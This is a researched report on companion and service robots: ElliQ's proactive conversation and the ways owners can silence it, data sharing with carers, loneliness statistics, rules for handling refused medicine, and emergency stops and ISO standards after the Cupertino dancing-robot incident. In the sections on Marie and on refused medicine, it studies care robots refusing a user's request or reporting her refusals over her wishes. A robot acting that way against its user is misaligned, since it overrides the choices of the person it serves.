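When a robot speaks before it acts, its owner can object sooner. ElliQ, a companion robot for older people who live alone, starts conversations several times a day, and its owner can say no. It sits on a table and looks like a small desk lamp beside a touch screen. Its head swivels and lights up, but it has no wheels or arms.

Intuition Robotics, an Israeli company, put its robot ElliQ on sale in 2022. *To Stay in Her Home, She Let In an A.I. Robot* (Saslow, 2026) reports that a few thousand have gone to older Americans since 2023, mostly through nonprofits and state health departments. New York State's Office for the Aging planned to give out 834 and had delivered more than 300 by September 2023, according to Fortune (2023). The robot was still on sale in August 2026. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the price as $250 to start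 and at least $40 a month, though people in programmes like New York's pay nothing.

### How ElliQ chooses when to speak

Before it speaks, ElliQ estimates how open its owner is to conversation from its observations, its memory of earlier conversations and the habits it has learned. Dor Skuler, the company's co-founder, described the result to Saslow as an availability score from 0 to 100. The robot talks if the score is high, but if the score is slightly lower, it shifts on the table, pulses its light or shows something on the screen. The owner can ignore these signals, just as a visitor can ignore the mall robot's few steps towards them.

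The software then chooses a subject by ranking a few dozen goals, such as getting the owner to drink, move about, take medicine or contact a friend. It adds personal memories and checks the wording against safety rules. In Skuler's example, the robot asks how the owner slept, mentions the stomach ache that kept her awake earlier in the week, when she was worried about a friend, and offers coffee or breathing exercises.

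The score estimates how likely a person is to respond, not whether she wants company. Jan Worrell, an 85-year-old widow on the coast of Washington State, turned down a game and a joke in her first days with ElliQ. "No. But thank you," she told it. If the software counts a polite refusal as a response, courteous people will seem more available than people who ignore the robot. Outsiders cannot check whether it does because the software is proprietary, as *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* points out.

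Worrell later grew fond of the robot and told her yoga group about it. If it had treated her first refusals as final, she would not have come to enjoy it. Other people never warm to being approached. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), some of whom were company staff, found in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* that ElliQ's habit of starting conversations surprised or annoyed some users. They concluded that the robot best suits people who live alone and don't consider themselves socially active. The *Recommendations* paper cites other studies in which people found such behaviour rude, intrusive or patronising.

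### How an owner silences it

Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ User Manual* (2024) describes several ways for owners to override the robot. Saying "no" or "maybe later" ends the current offer, and pressing a dial on the base silences the robot at once. "ElliQ, be quiet" stops it from starting conversations for an hour, or for as long as the owner specifies. "ElliQ, you're talking too much" makes it start fewer conversations from then on. The robot also goes quiet automatically at night.

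ElliQ's owner has more ways to refuse than a stranger in a mall, who can usually only decline or walk away. The dial is especially useful because it doesn't depend on the robot understanding speech. But the manual recommends placing ElliQ up to 12 feet from the owner's usual seat, and someone who has trouble standing may not be able to reach the dial from there.

The manual lists no command for turning off one subject while keeping the rest. An owner who wants medicine reminders but no jokes has to rely on the robot learning this from her answers. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the robot adjusts its suggestions to account for what a user would rather not do. Two of the paper's seven authors work for Intuition Robotics.

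Unplugging the robot always stops it, but this may be hard for someone who has become attached to it. An unplugged ElliQ goes dark and slumps forward, as Worrell's did when a storm cut the power to her house. She told her friends that it had looked so lifeless "it broke my heart".

An owner can also ask ElliQ to forget details or ask Intuition Robotics to delete her data, the company's general manager told Quiroz-Gutierrez. Otherwise, the company keeps personal information for at least six years after someone stops using the robot, according to its *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025). ElliQ needs to observe more than a device that waits for a command does, because its software has to decide whether to start a conversation. Its camera and microphones monitor the surroundings partly for this purpose. The manual describes the camera as a motion detector that takes no pictures without permission.

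### What relatives and carers learn, and who agrees to it

Relatives and carers can connect to ElliQ through a phone app only after the user has added them as contacts. ElliQ's manual, privacy policy and website, together with Berlinger and colleagues, describe who decides what passes between the user and these contacts.

| Situation | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A relative suggests a reminder or a health goal | ElliQ puts the suggestion to the user | The user |
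| The user connects a doctor or nurse | The professional can set medicine instructions and appointment reminders | The user agrees to the connection, and the professional sets the instructions |
| The user has pain or feels unwell | ElliQ can update her main contact | The user, who must have given explicit consent |
| The user asks for help | ElliQ can notify a contact | The user |
| The company believes that sharing will protect someone's safety | It may pass on personal information without telling the user | The company, which accepts no duty to do so |

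The emergency exception in the last row is in tension with the company's published code of ethics, which promises to share data only with the user's "explicit and specific permission". The exception is easy to defend, but a user who had heard only the promise would not expect it. The code also commits the company to making sure that users truly understand what they are agreeing to, yet the privacy policy treats use of the robot as agreement.

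While developing ElliQ, the team discussed whether a carer who pays for the robot should have a claim on its data. They decided that the robot's loyalty belonged to the user. But a user can still share more than she may realise, because Intuition Robotics' phone app, *ElliQ Connect*, lets contacts see the status of a reminder and track whether she takes her medicine. If she tells ElliQ that she doesn't want her tablet, a daughter who uses the app may therefore find out.

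Other organisations also have an interest in the data. Washington State began paying for ElliQ in 2026 through Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for Americans on low incomes. According to The Robot Report, information from ElliQ tracks how independent a person remains, and the company can share it with Medicaid or long-term care providers. A doctor could use a record of decline to arrange help early, but an insurer could also use it to decide what care to pay for.

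When a New York widow fell in her television room, ElliQ heard her call and dialled her neighbour, then her daughter in another state. The widow was shaken but unhurt. ElliQ could help because she was able to call out and was close enough for it to hear. According to ElliQ's guide for care managers in New York, the robot cannot detect falls and is not an emergency device. If a user mentions an emergency, the robot tells them to contact their doctor or the emergency services.

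### What the loneliness figures show

Broadbent and colleagues report the most detailed figures. They approached 278 people who had received ElliQ free through health and care organisations, and surveyed the 173 who responded, all of whom had used the robot for at least 30 days. Of the 173 respondents, 80% agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot, 74% rated their quality of life as better or very much better, and 56% agreed that it helped them connect with other people.

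The people who answered had used the robot on more days than those who didn't. About 138 people reported feeling less lonely. The share of everyone approached who felt this way could be anywhere from 50% to 87%, depending on how many of the 105 who didn't answer felt the same. Even 50% would be encouraging, but there was no control group. Some people might have felt less lonely anyway as their grief after a bereavement eased, or because of the attention they received through the programme.

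New York's result is better known and harder to interpret. Broadbent and colleagues report it as a 95% reduction in loneliness among 107 users, some of whom were also among the 173. *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026), an announcement from the University of Texas Medical Branch's Sealy Center on Aging, gives the company's figure as 95% of participants reporting less loneliness. These claims differ, because total loneliness may hardly change if 95 people in 100 each feel only slightly better. The New York sample also included only people who had kept the robot for at least 30 days, which leaves out anyone who returned it sooner.

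Broadbent and colleagues chose a short questionnaire because the alternatives seemed too complicated, and they had ElliQ itself ask users the questions. People may find it awkward to tell a friendly robot that it has not helped them.

Skuler told investors that people interact with ElliQ an average of 41 times a day, or about once every 23 minutes over a 16-hour day. This shows that people use the robot, but not how often they wanted it to speak, because the figure doesn't separate conversations the owner started from those the robot started, or count refusals.

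Controlled studies of other robots give mixed support. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which loneliness, isolation and depression improved significantly more in the half who received a care robot. In a study of another robot, Hyodol, loneliness scores fell in some groups of users, but the changes were not statistically significant.

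In October 2026, the Texas team was recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with ElliQ for about eight weeks, to learn what they find useful and what does not fit into their day. "If ElliQ doesn't fit into someone's life, that is a finding too," said Melissa Morrow, who leads the study. The study's interviews could show why people refuse the robot's offers. Measuring how much ElliQ reduces loneliness would still require the randomised trials that Broadbent and colleagues call for.

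### A rule for refused medicine

An owner who turns down a game of trivia loses little, so ElliQ can accept the answer and stop talking. A refusal is harder to handle when it concerns something that protects the person's health. Newsday describes Robbie, a robot in New Hampshire that several times a day rolls into the living room of Brian Marquis, who has lived with a brain injury since 2012. The robot asks whether he wants to exercise now and tells him to answer yes or no. He says yes and stands up. If the robot had asked him to take a heart tablet and he had said no, it would have needed a rule for what to do next.

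The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson developed such a rule, and their article *Robot Be Good* (2010) describes a robot that used it. They programmed Nao, a knee-high humanoid, to find a patient, bring her medicine and remind her to take it. If she refuses, the robot can accept her answer, remind her again later or email an overseer, who is usually a doctor.

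The robot weighs three duties: to help the patient benefit from the medicine, to prevent the harm of going without it, and to respect her autonomy, meaning her right as a competent adult to decide for herself. A reminder intrudes on her autonomy a little, and telling the doctor intrudes more.

The Andersons derived the balance between these duties from example cases instead of assigning weights themselves. In earlier work with the computer scientist Chris Armen, they had built a program that advised health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try to change his mind. For each case, they scored how far each option satisfied or violated each duty, from −2 to +2, and supplied the answer on which ethicists agreed. In one case, a patient refuses, because of a long-held religious belief, an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, and the health worker should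 accept his decision. In another, the patient refuses the same drug out of an irrational fear of medicines, and the health worker should try again to change his mind. Harm and benefit are the same in both cases, so only the difference in autonomy can account for the different answers.

The program learned through inductive logic programming, a method that searches for a general rule consistent with a set of examples. It started with a rule to challenge every refusal. It added conditions until the rule no longer covered any case in which the ethicists would accept the refusal, then added clauses to cover any remaining cases in which they would not. The resulting rule was that a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or lose a great deal of benefit.

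The program derived this rule from four of the 18 possible cases, and the rule gave the ethicists' answer in the other 14. Learning it from so few cases is impressive, but all 18 used the same three duties and the same coarse scale. The test showed that the program could complete the Andersons' scheme, but it did not show that the scheme captures everything relevant to a real refusal.

### One afternoon, worked through

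The doctor tells the robot when each medicine is due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm takes to develop, the greatest benefit the medicine could bring, and how long before that benefit is lost. The robot recalculates as time passes and contacts the doctor only once the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. A heart tablet is due at noon. If the patient misses it, harm could reach the maximum of 2 after eight hours, and lost benefit could reach 2 after twelve. If harm grows steadily, it is 2 × *t* / 8 after *t* hours. Suppose the robot reminds the patient again when harm reaches 0.5 or lost benefit reaches 1, and emails the doctor when harm reaches 1 or lost benefit reaches 2.

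| Time | Harm | Benefit lost | What the robot does if she keeps refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 0 | 0 | Reminds her, then accepts her refusal |
| 14:00 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Reminds her again |
| 16:00 | 1 | 0.67 | Emails the doctor |

If someone refuses a vitamin tablet, and missing it does no harm and loses a benefit of only 1 over 24 hours, the robot says nothing more until the next tablet is due and never contacts the doctor.

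This handles a refusal better than a fixed number of reminders, because the robot leaves people alone about trivial things. But the result depends heavily on the doctor's estimates. For the heart tablet, the email goes out at 14:00 if she enters four hours instead of eight, and at 20:00 if she enters sixteen.

The five pieces of information do not include the patient's reason for refusing. She may have a religious objection, feel sick after each dose or have already taken the tablet from another packet. In the earlier program, the reason was decisive, but a health worker had to judge whether the patient's decision was autonomous. A robot that measures only time and harm treats all these refusals the same way until a human asks the patient why she refused.

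The Andersons hold that machines should act on their own only where ethicists agree on the right answer. This limit is sensible, but it doesn't settle how to handle refusals that ethicists disagree about, which include some of the most common ones in care.

### What older people and carers want

In *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey*, Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016) put one such case to 21 focus groups in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and France. The 122 participants included 55 older people, 30 informal carers such as relatives, and 37 professional caregivers.

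The groups discussed Marie, a fictional woman of 78 with leg ulcers. Walking would help them heal, but it hurts and she is afraid of falling. Several times a day, her robot suggests that they go to the window together, but she ignores it. She also sends it to the kitchen for water, although her nurse would like her to walk there herself and have the robot carry the drink back. When the nurse asks whether she is moving more, Marie says she is.

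The robot in this story is a re-enablement coach, meant to help people keep doing things for themselves. The researchers wanted to know whether it could refuse to fetch the water so that Marie would have to get up.

Most of the older participants thought the user should stay in control, even when other people disapproved of her choices. One defended an adult's right "not to put up with being nagged at". Informal carers and professionals largely agreed, although some professionals could imagine overruling a user for safety. Participants generally welcomed reminders, as long as the robot was gentle and did not interrupt a good film. They were more divided about a robot that urged people to exercise.

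Bedaf and colleagues point out that a robot that always obeys and fetches the water may leave Marie less able to fetch it herself, so she could lose the independence it was meant to protect. It is less clear that the older participants knowingly accepted this trade-off. In the paper's count of topics, carers and professionals raised long-term independence but none of the older people's groups did, although its discussion reports that the tension came up in every group.

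Refusing would also be a crude way to coach Marie. Some older participants feared that she would become dehydrated, and informal carers worried that she might be unable to get up that day. The robot would eventually have to give in, which would teach her that waiting works. It could instead offer to walk beside her and carry the glass, which would encourage the same effort without making her drink depend on it.

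Participants were less consistent about agreements made in advance. Some of the people who insisted on control also thought that anyone who had accepted such a robot should put up with its prompting. One compared ignoring the prompts to seeing a doctor and not taking the medicine. Some informal carers suggested giving the robot to someone else if the user wouldn't cooperate. A person who depends on the robot for water would then risk losing that help by refusing.

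The participants were volunteers giving opinions about a story, and the Birmingham group had seen the robot only on video. People might wish a robot had been more insistent after lying awake with an infected leg, or want less prompting after living with it for a month.

### When memory or judgement is failing

Informal carers supported autonomy but thought it less important to let people with cognitive impairment decide for themselves, and professionals took a similar view. The older people recruited for the study had no cognitive decline, so it did not include the views of those to whom this exception would apply. ElliQ is not designed for people with severe cognitive impairment, which avoids part of the problem, but a user's memory can deteriorate after the robot arrives.

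The argument for overriding such a refusal is that the person may not be making a decision. A man who believes it is 1985 and that he is in perfect health is not weighing the risks of skipping his heart tablet. Leaving him alone out of respect for his autonomy could be neglect.

But a diagnosis of dementia does not show that someone cannot make a particular decision. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, carers must presume that an adult can decide until there is evidence otherwise, and must assess the person's ability to make that specific decision. Carers may not treat an unwise choice as proof that the person lacks this ability. If the person does lack it, whoever decides for them must still consider their wishes and feelings. A refusal may also have a reason that carers need to know. A woman who can't explain her treatment may push a tablet away because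 it hurts to swallow, and crushing pills into her food without finding that out would leave the pain untreated.

Reminders work differently on someone who forgets them. A person with a good memory who has said no three times will probably get annoyed, and the robot can learn to stop. A person who forgets each conversation hears the question as new every time. If she has a 20% chance of agreeing each time, independently of the last, asking ten times gives an 89% chance of at least one yes. The robot could record that yes as consent even if she had already refused nine times. It therefore needs a limit on how often it asks, and its log should keep the refusals as well as the final answer.

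A robot could at least change when or how it asks before it escalates. It could wait until after lunch, or play a message from a relative the person trusts. A good care worker would also try these approaches, and they leave the person able to refuse.

### Whether telling someone settles it

Notifying a human does not avoid the whole conflict, but it is often the right response when someone can fix the cause of a refusal. The robot forces nobody, and a person with better judgement takes over. Unlike the Andersons' robot, that person can ask the patient why she refused her tablet, learn that the medicine makes her dizzy, and call the doctor about a different dose.

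However, a report from the robot would expose Marie, who told her nurse that she was walking more. Accurate information would help the nurse treat her ulcers, but Marie could no longer decide what to tell the nurse. The older participants in the study seemed relaxed about this, and one remarked that home carers pass on information too. But a home carer visits for an hour and can keep a small secret, while a robot is there all day. Informal carers thought that the doctor had to be told, perhaps in confidence, if someone failed to follow prescribed treatment. A list of missed doses could also strengthen the case for moving someone like Worrell, whose main goal was to stay in her house and whose relatives had gently suggested that she move to a care centre or closer to family. She might therefore stop telling the robot the truth.

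Notifications also take up staff attention. Suppose a care manager has 60 clients, each of whom gets four medicine reminders a day and refuses one in twenty. If the robots report every refusal, she receives 12 alerts a day. If one refusal in 50 is dangerous, she receives an alert about a dangerous one roughly every four days. Staff who receive so many needless alerts tend to stop reading them closely, a problem known as alarm fatigue. A rule like the Andersons', which weighs harm and waits before reporting a refusal, would help a great deal. If it cut the alerts to two a day without losing any dangerous ones, about one alert in eight would be about a dangerous refusal.

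In their work with ElliQ, Broadbent and colleagues found that family doctors and geriatricians had no time to read detailed daily reports on dozens of patients. The team designed a weekly summary instead and concluded that doctors would need to be paid to read it. A weekly summary can show that a patient keeps refusing her blood pressure tablets, but it comes too late to help with a dose she has to take by this evening.

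Sometimes nobody is there to respond. ElliQ's guide for New York care managers says they aren't expected to monitor updates consistently or respond at once. That's fair to the staff, but a client who has agreed to share updates may think someone is watching when nobody is. Relatives may be far away, and Worrell's closest one was more than 100 miles away. A remote operator could answer faster, but this would let another stranger see into the home.

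In the worked example, the robot emails the doctor at 16:00 and the harm reaches its maximum at 20:00. If the doctor doesn't read the email until 21:00, the robot has followed its rule but hasn't protected the patient. If reading the message and reaching the patient usually take six hours, the robot would have to send it by 14:00. But at that hour it would normally just remind the patient again, and some patients would then take the tablet. When the carer is absent, the robot therefore has to send alerts earlier and more often, and it will disclose more refusals that would have resolved without the carer.

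Even if a carer arrives in time, the patient may still say no. If the patient is competent, the carer can accept her answer or ask again, as the robot could, and has no more right than the robot to force her. But a person now knows about the refusal and may get the blame if something goes wrong.

The participants' idea of agreeing in advance is more useful here than it was for prompting. While she is well, a patient could decide with her doctor which medicines are important enough to report, whom the robot should tell and how long it should wait first. Letting the robot report a refusal is also a smaller concession than agreeing to obey it, because she can still refuse the tablet. ElliQ already asks users for consent before it sends updates to a care manager, though not for each medicine separately. The agreement would have to cover what happens if she later tells the robot not to inform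 her daughter. For a dose that is dangerous to miss, it would also need to name a second contact who has agreed to answer when the first does not.

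## The Cupertino restaurant robot and how an emergency stop works

A carer may have hours to respond when a patient refuses a tablet, but restaurant staff have only seconds to stop a robot that is swinging its arms beside a table. Staff at a Haidilao restaurant in Cupertino, California, had trouble doing so in early 2026, and a video of them trying spread widely that March. Haidilao is a Chinese hot pot chain, where diners cook their food in simmering broth at the table.

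### What happened at the table

The robot was a humanoid entertainer in an apron that read "I'm good". Ngo (2026), in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao*, relays an employee's account from The Mercury News. Staff controlled the robot remotely, and it danced, greeted customers and gave high-fives, but did not serve food. During one dance it came too close to a table and knocked plates and chopsticks to the floor. A worker grabbed it from behind while trying to open its control app. The robot kept swinging its sauce-covered hands, so two more workers came to help, and all three had to duck repeatedly.

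The robot kept going for about another minute, according to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes it waving its arms from side to side and kicking its legs while diners watched. The employee said the only consequence was a few spilled sauces.

The employee and Haidilao gave different accounts of the cause. The employee said that someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance than usual. *Restaurant staff struggle to restrain dancing robot causing dining room chaos*, in The Daily Beast, quotes the explanation that someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space". Haidilao told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control". The company said the routine was preprogrammed, but a guest had asked for the robot to come closer to the table than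 usual, where it did not have enough room. eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026) also quotes the company's statement.

Both accounts could be true, since staff may have moved the robot for a guest and then selected the wrong dance. But they call for different remedies. If someone selected the wrong dance, the app should require confirmation before a vigorous dance or disable such dances indoors. If the trouble began with the guest's request, the restaurant needs a minimum distance from tables that staff cannot waive for a guest. A log of the commands the robot received would show which dance someone chose and when.

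A third version comes from an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor's AI-generated entry, *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California*, attributes the harm to an AI malfunction. The restaurant's explanation does not make the danger to diners any smaller, but nobody has published evidence of a fault. If the robot correctly performed the dance someone had selected, a technician would find nothing to repair.

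The American Bazaar says the robot appears to be an X2 from AgiBot, the company behind the Shanghai shop robots. It is unclear whether the robot had a separate stop control and, if so, whether the staff knew about it. Joanna Stern, NBC News's chief technology analyst, said that it must have had a kill switch, and eWeek suggests that the three workers either could not use it or did not know it existed. These are inferences from a short video. A worker looking at a phone while holding the robot could mean that the only stop was in the app, or that the robot had a button nobody could reach.

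### A kick in Xinjiang

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot in a clown wig kicked a boy in the stomach during a show at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* reports that the robot was probably a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and was performing martial arts moves near children without clear barriers. The boy's mother said he was not seriously hurt but criticised the staff for responding slowly, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*. Nobody has established exactly why the kick hit him.

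Prada (2026), citing Futurism, reports in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* that a G1 weighs about 70 pounds (32 kg) and its joints can produce more than 100 newton metres of torque. At a foot 0.6 metres from the hip, 100 newton metres of torque gives a steady push of about 170 newtons, roughly the weight of a 17 kg child. A moving leg can hit much harder because it also has momentum.

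A worse injury followed that August at a science museum in Hubei province. According to the OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), another AI-generated entry, a Unitree humanoid giving a martial arts demonstration kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth, and her family settled with the museum's operator.

The Cupertino dance and the Xinjiang kick were both scripted movements, although in Xinjiang a person may have triggered the kick by remote control. Neither robot was proactive, and neither adjusted its movements for a table or a child in the way. Both would have been safer with some judgement of their own. A robot that checks the space around it could refuse to start a dance within arm's reach of a diner. In *The robot didn't go rogue*, Boran asks for this kind of "safe refusal" when customers push a robot outside the conditions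 it was designed for. A refusal would have disappointed the guest in Cupertino, but few people would object to that sort of initiative.

### Why a button would have helped in only one case

An emergency stop depends on a person noticing the danger and reacting. In Cupertino, people had about a minute to do that. If the arms were swinging once a second, a stop within five seconds would have prevented more than 50 swings. In Xinjiang, a button would probably have been useless, because a spin kick takes around half a second and an attendant who saw the boy step forward would barely have begun to move in that time.

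Only something already in place could have protected him, such as a barrier or a protective stop triggered by the robot's own sensors. The sensors must react while the person is still some distance away:

distance = approach speed × time the robot needs to stop + the robot's reach

Suppose a child runs at 2 metres per second, the robot needs half a second to detect her and end its kick, and its leg reaches 0.7 metres. The robot must then begin to stop when she is 1.7 metres away. At a show where children crowd within a metre of the performer, it would hardly dance, and its operator would be tempted to switch the sensors off. A rope two metres from the robot would be cheaper and would work if someone kept the children behind it.

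Engineers have published approach speeds for calculations like this, mainly with adult workers in mind. ISO (2024), in its draft standard for service robots, tells designers using such data to consider whether the figures suit the people expected around the robot, "especially for elderly people and children".

The two stops also end differently. An emergency stop lasts until someone resets it by hand, and the reset itself must not restart the machine. After a protective stop, the robot may carry on once the person has moved away, like the lobby robot resuming its approach. If the robot at the show had made only a protective stop, it might have resumed its routine while staff were kneeling beside the child.

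### Three ways of stopping a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop based on what happens to the power driving the machine's moving parts.

| Category | Power to the motors | A wheeled robot with a stable base | A robot balancing on two legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Brakes hold the wheels and the robot stays upright | Collapses or topples |
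| 1 | Stays on until the robot has stopped, then goes off | Slows under control, then the brakes hold it | Has to sit or kneel before the power goes off |
| 2 | Stays on after the robot has stopped | Stands still with live motors | Stands still and keeps its balance |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the power off. This protects people from a machine that restarts because of a fault. Category 2 can be used for ordinary stops, and for protective stops on industrial robots if a safety system keeps checking that the machine stays still.

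The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on the hazard. If a gripper is crushing someone's fingers, one more second of powered motion may be too long. A heavy cart at full speed may stop sooner when its motors help brake it than when it loses power.

A two-legged robot needs power to stay standing, but under the rule, the only type of stop that keeps it standing does not count as an emergency stop. In Cupertino, suddenly cutting the power could have left three people holding the robot's full weight by a strap beside a table of hot food.

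### The energy in a fall

How badly a falling robot could hurt someone depends mostly on its mass and height. A G1 is about 1.3 metres tall. As a rough model, treat it as a uniform rod standing on its end, with its centre of mass 0.65 metres above the floor. If it topples over, gravity releases

*E* = *m* × *g* × *h* = 32 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.65 m ≈ 204 joules

This is roughly the energy of a 10 kg sack dropped from two metres. The top of a toppling rod lands faster than an object dropped from the same height. Its speed is the square root of 3 × *g* × *L*, where *L* is the rod's length. For this robot, that gives 6.2 metres per second, or about 22 km/h. If the robot is leaning by five degrees when the power goes off, it hits the floor about one second later. An attentive adult could step aside in that time, but a toddler or someone with a walking frame might not be able to.

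The rod is close to the worst case. A robot whose joints go limp usually folds at the knees and lands closer to its feet, and friction in the joints absorbs some of the energy. A robot with stiff legs, or one that loses power halfway through a kick, falls more like the rod.

AgiBot's wheeled G2 makes a useful comparison. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, its 185 kg carry

½ × 185 kg × (1.5 m/s)² ≈ 208 joules

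A G1 standing still therefore has about as much energy to release as a G2, which is almost six times as heavy, moving at full speed. Cutting the power to the G1 releases that energy, whereas the G2 can brake to a harmless stop. If its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, it travels another 56 centimetres before stopping.

A wheeled robot does not always stop safely. Cutting its power is safe only if it can hold its position without it. A robot on a ramp needs brakes that close when the power fails, or it will roll away. An arm holding a tray can sag, and a robot that balances on two wheels, like a self-balancing scooter, falls over without power just as a walking one does. A tall robot can also tip forward if it brakes too sharply.

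Sitting or kneeling first greatly reduces the danger. If the G1 lowers its centre of mass to 0.35 metres, the energy left to release drops to about 110 joules, and a robot resting on its hands and knees is unlikely to topple. But getting down might take two seconds, during which its motors could still hurt someone caught underneath. Designers could also pad the robot, make it lighter or keep people at least its own height away, which is about 1.3 metres for a G1.

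### A stop that does not rely on the dance program

When a worker taps "stop" in an app, the command goes through the phone, a wireless link and the robot's communication software. It may then go to the same computer that is running the dance. If that computer has frozen or is too overloaded to process messages, the fault that made someone need the stop command also blocks it. Pepper's spoken stop command failed in a similar way at the Paris science museum, because the conversation software did not register that the robot was dancing.

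A wired emergency stop avoids these steps. In a typical design, current flows through the button all the time. Pressing the button breaks the circuit, and without that current the motor drives cannot produce force, whatever commands the main computer sends. A broken wire also cuts the current, so the robot halts instead of running without a working stop.

A wireless handset can approach this standard if it sends a signal many times a second and the robot stops as soon as several signals in a row go missing. A dead battery then stops the robot, as a broken wire would. The drawback is false alarms, because the many phones and wireless networks in a crowded restaurant can interfere with the signal. These are a nuisance on a wheeled robot but might cause a walking robot to fall.

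The walking robot also complicates the principle, because it cannot kneel without the software that keeps it balanced. In *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, Novanta, a supplier that helps write one of those standards, asks how to design safety systems for machines that can lose stability.

Designers could trust the balance software for a limited time. A separate safety controller receives the stop command, signals the robot to kneel and starts a two-second timer. When the time is up, the controller cuts the power whether or not the robot has knelt. If the balance software works 99 times in 100, one stop in 100 ends in a fall, whereas an immediate power cut would end in a fall nearly every time. In the worst case, the robot moves uncontrolled for two more seconds and then falls, so people nearby still need to keep clear.

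### Reaching it, recognising it and knowing how to use it

A well-designed emergency stop circuit is useless if nobody can reach the button. The workers in Cupertino approached the robot from behind and still had to duck. A button on its chest would have forced one of them to reach between its swinging arms. A button on its back would have been better. A handset on a supervisor's belt, or a large button on the nearest wall with a reliable signal to the robot, would have let someone stop it from a distance. A phone app can also do this, but only for someone who has the right phone, has unlocked it and can find the right screen.

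Labelling matters most to people who have never seen the robot before. The usual emergency stop is a red button on a yellow background, which many people recognise from escalators and factory machines. In an app, "stop" is listed among the dances and greetings. A diner sitting next to the robot may be the first to see that its hand is about to hit the pot, but she probably has no access to the app.

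If every bystander can reach an emergency stop button, children will press it, and the consequences depend on the robot. Stopping a wheeled tray carrier only delays a meal, but if the button cuts the power to a walking robot, the robot may fall on the child who pressed it. A public button on a walking robot should therefore make it kneel before the power is cut, while trained staff keep a separate control that cuts the power immediately.

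Staff also have to know how to stop the robot. Suppose one in four of a restaurant's floor staff knows how, and three are nearby when something goes wrong. The chance that none of the three knows how is ¾ × ¾ × ¾, or about 42%. Training half the staff reduces it to 12.5%. Restaurants have high turnover, so training staff only when the robot arrives will not keep the share that high for long. Boran argues that switching a robot off has to be "obvious, immediate, and practiced". Practice is the easiest of these to neglect because most shifts pass without an incident.

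Haidilao put the robot back to work near the entrance, where it now dances more slowly, according to ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026). These changes are sensible because they make a collision less likely and less forceful. Neither the employee nor the company has said publicly that the restaurant added a stop button or trained its staff to use one.

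### The standard for service robots

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots like the one in Cupertino. The current edition dates from 2014 and covers personal care robots. A second edition will extend it to personal and commercial service robots. ISO lists this edition as a final draft awaiting formal approval, and it had not been published by 21 September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).

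The 2024 draft covers stationary, mobile and wearable robots. It excludes toys, medical and military robots, flying and water-borne robots, anything that travels faster than 20 km/h, and cleaning robots and lawn mowers that have their own standards. It also drops the first edition's clauses on robots that carry people. Its scope is mainly human safety, so it would cover burns to diners more fully than broken plates.

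For most hazards, the draft has designers first try to make the robot safe by its construction, then add safeguards such as sensors and stops, and then give users information. In Cupertino, the first step would be a dance too slow and weak to hurt anyone, the second a sensor that stops the robot near a table, and the third a manual with instructions for staff to keep it away from diners. The company's account suggests that safety there depended heavily on people keeping to the usual setting, and they departed from it at one guest's request.

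Several of the draft's clauses relate to what went wrong. One covers protecting controls from unintended operation, which is relevant if someone selected the wrong dance. Others cover limits on a robot's operating space, wireless control devices, the labelling of manual controls, how a robot stops, and how people can move it in an emergency. A further clause covers a robot's autonomous decisions and actions, so the standard would also apply to a robot that started dancing on its own initiative. The duties fall on the manufacturer and the supplier, so a restaurant could buy a robot that meets the standard and still put it in the wrong place.

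### The standard for robots that must balance

ISO 25785-1 covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning that they need continuous control to stay balanced and could become unstable and fall over when the power goes off. They may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. According to the proposal for the standard, ISO had nothing suitable for such machines, since its rules for driverless trucks excluded them and its rules for industrial robots did not cover the risks of moving about.

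The text is at the committee draft stage, which comes before the final draft stage that ISO 13482 has reached. Neither ISO nor Le Fil Robotique gives a publication date. A second part will cover how companies install these robots and combine them with other equipment.

The word "industrial" limits the draft to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would have covered neither the restaurant nor the show in Xinjiang. The draft also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls.

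| Machine and place | ISO 13482, second edition | ISO 25785-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot serving customers in a shop | Covered | Not covered |
| Walking humanoid dancing in a restaurant | Covered, if it is supplied as a service robot | Not covered, because the public is present |
| Walking humanoid moving boxes in a closed factory | Not covered, because the use is industrial | Covered |
| The same humanoid, with an operator steering every step | Not covered | Not covered |
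| Floor-cleaning robot in a supermarket | Not covered, as other standards apply | Not covered |

The same G1 can therefore fall under one standard in a factory and the other at a fairground. Le Fil Robotique advises companies to decide where a robot will work, what it will do and who it will meet before they talk to a manufacturer. ISO 10218-1, the main standard for industrial robots, does not fill the gap either, because it excludes places open to the public (ISO, 2025).

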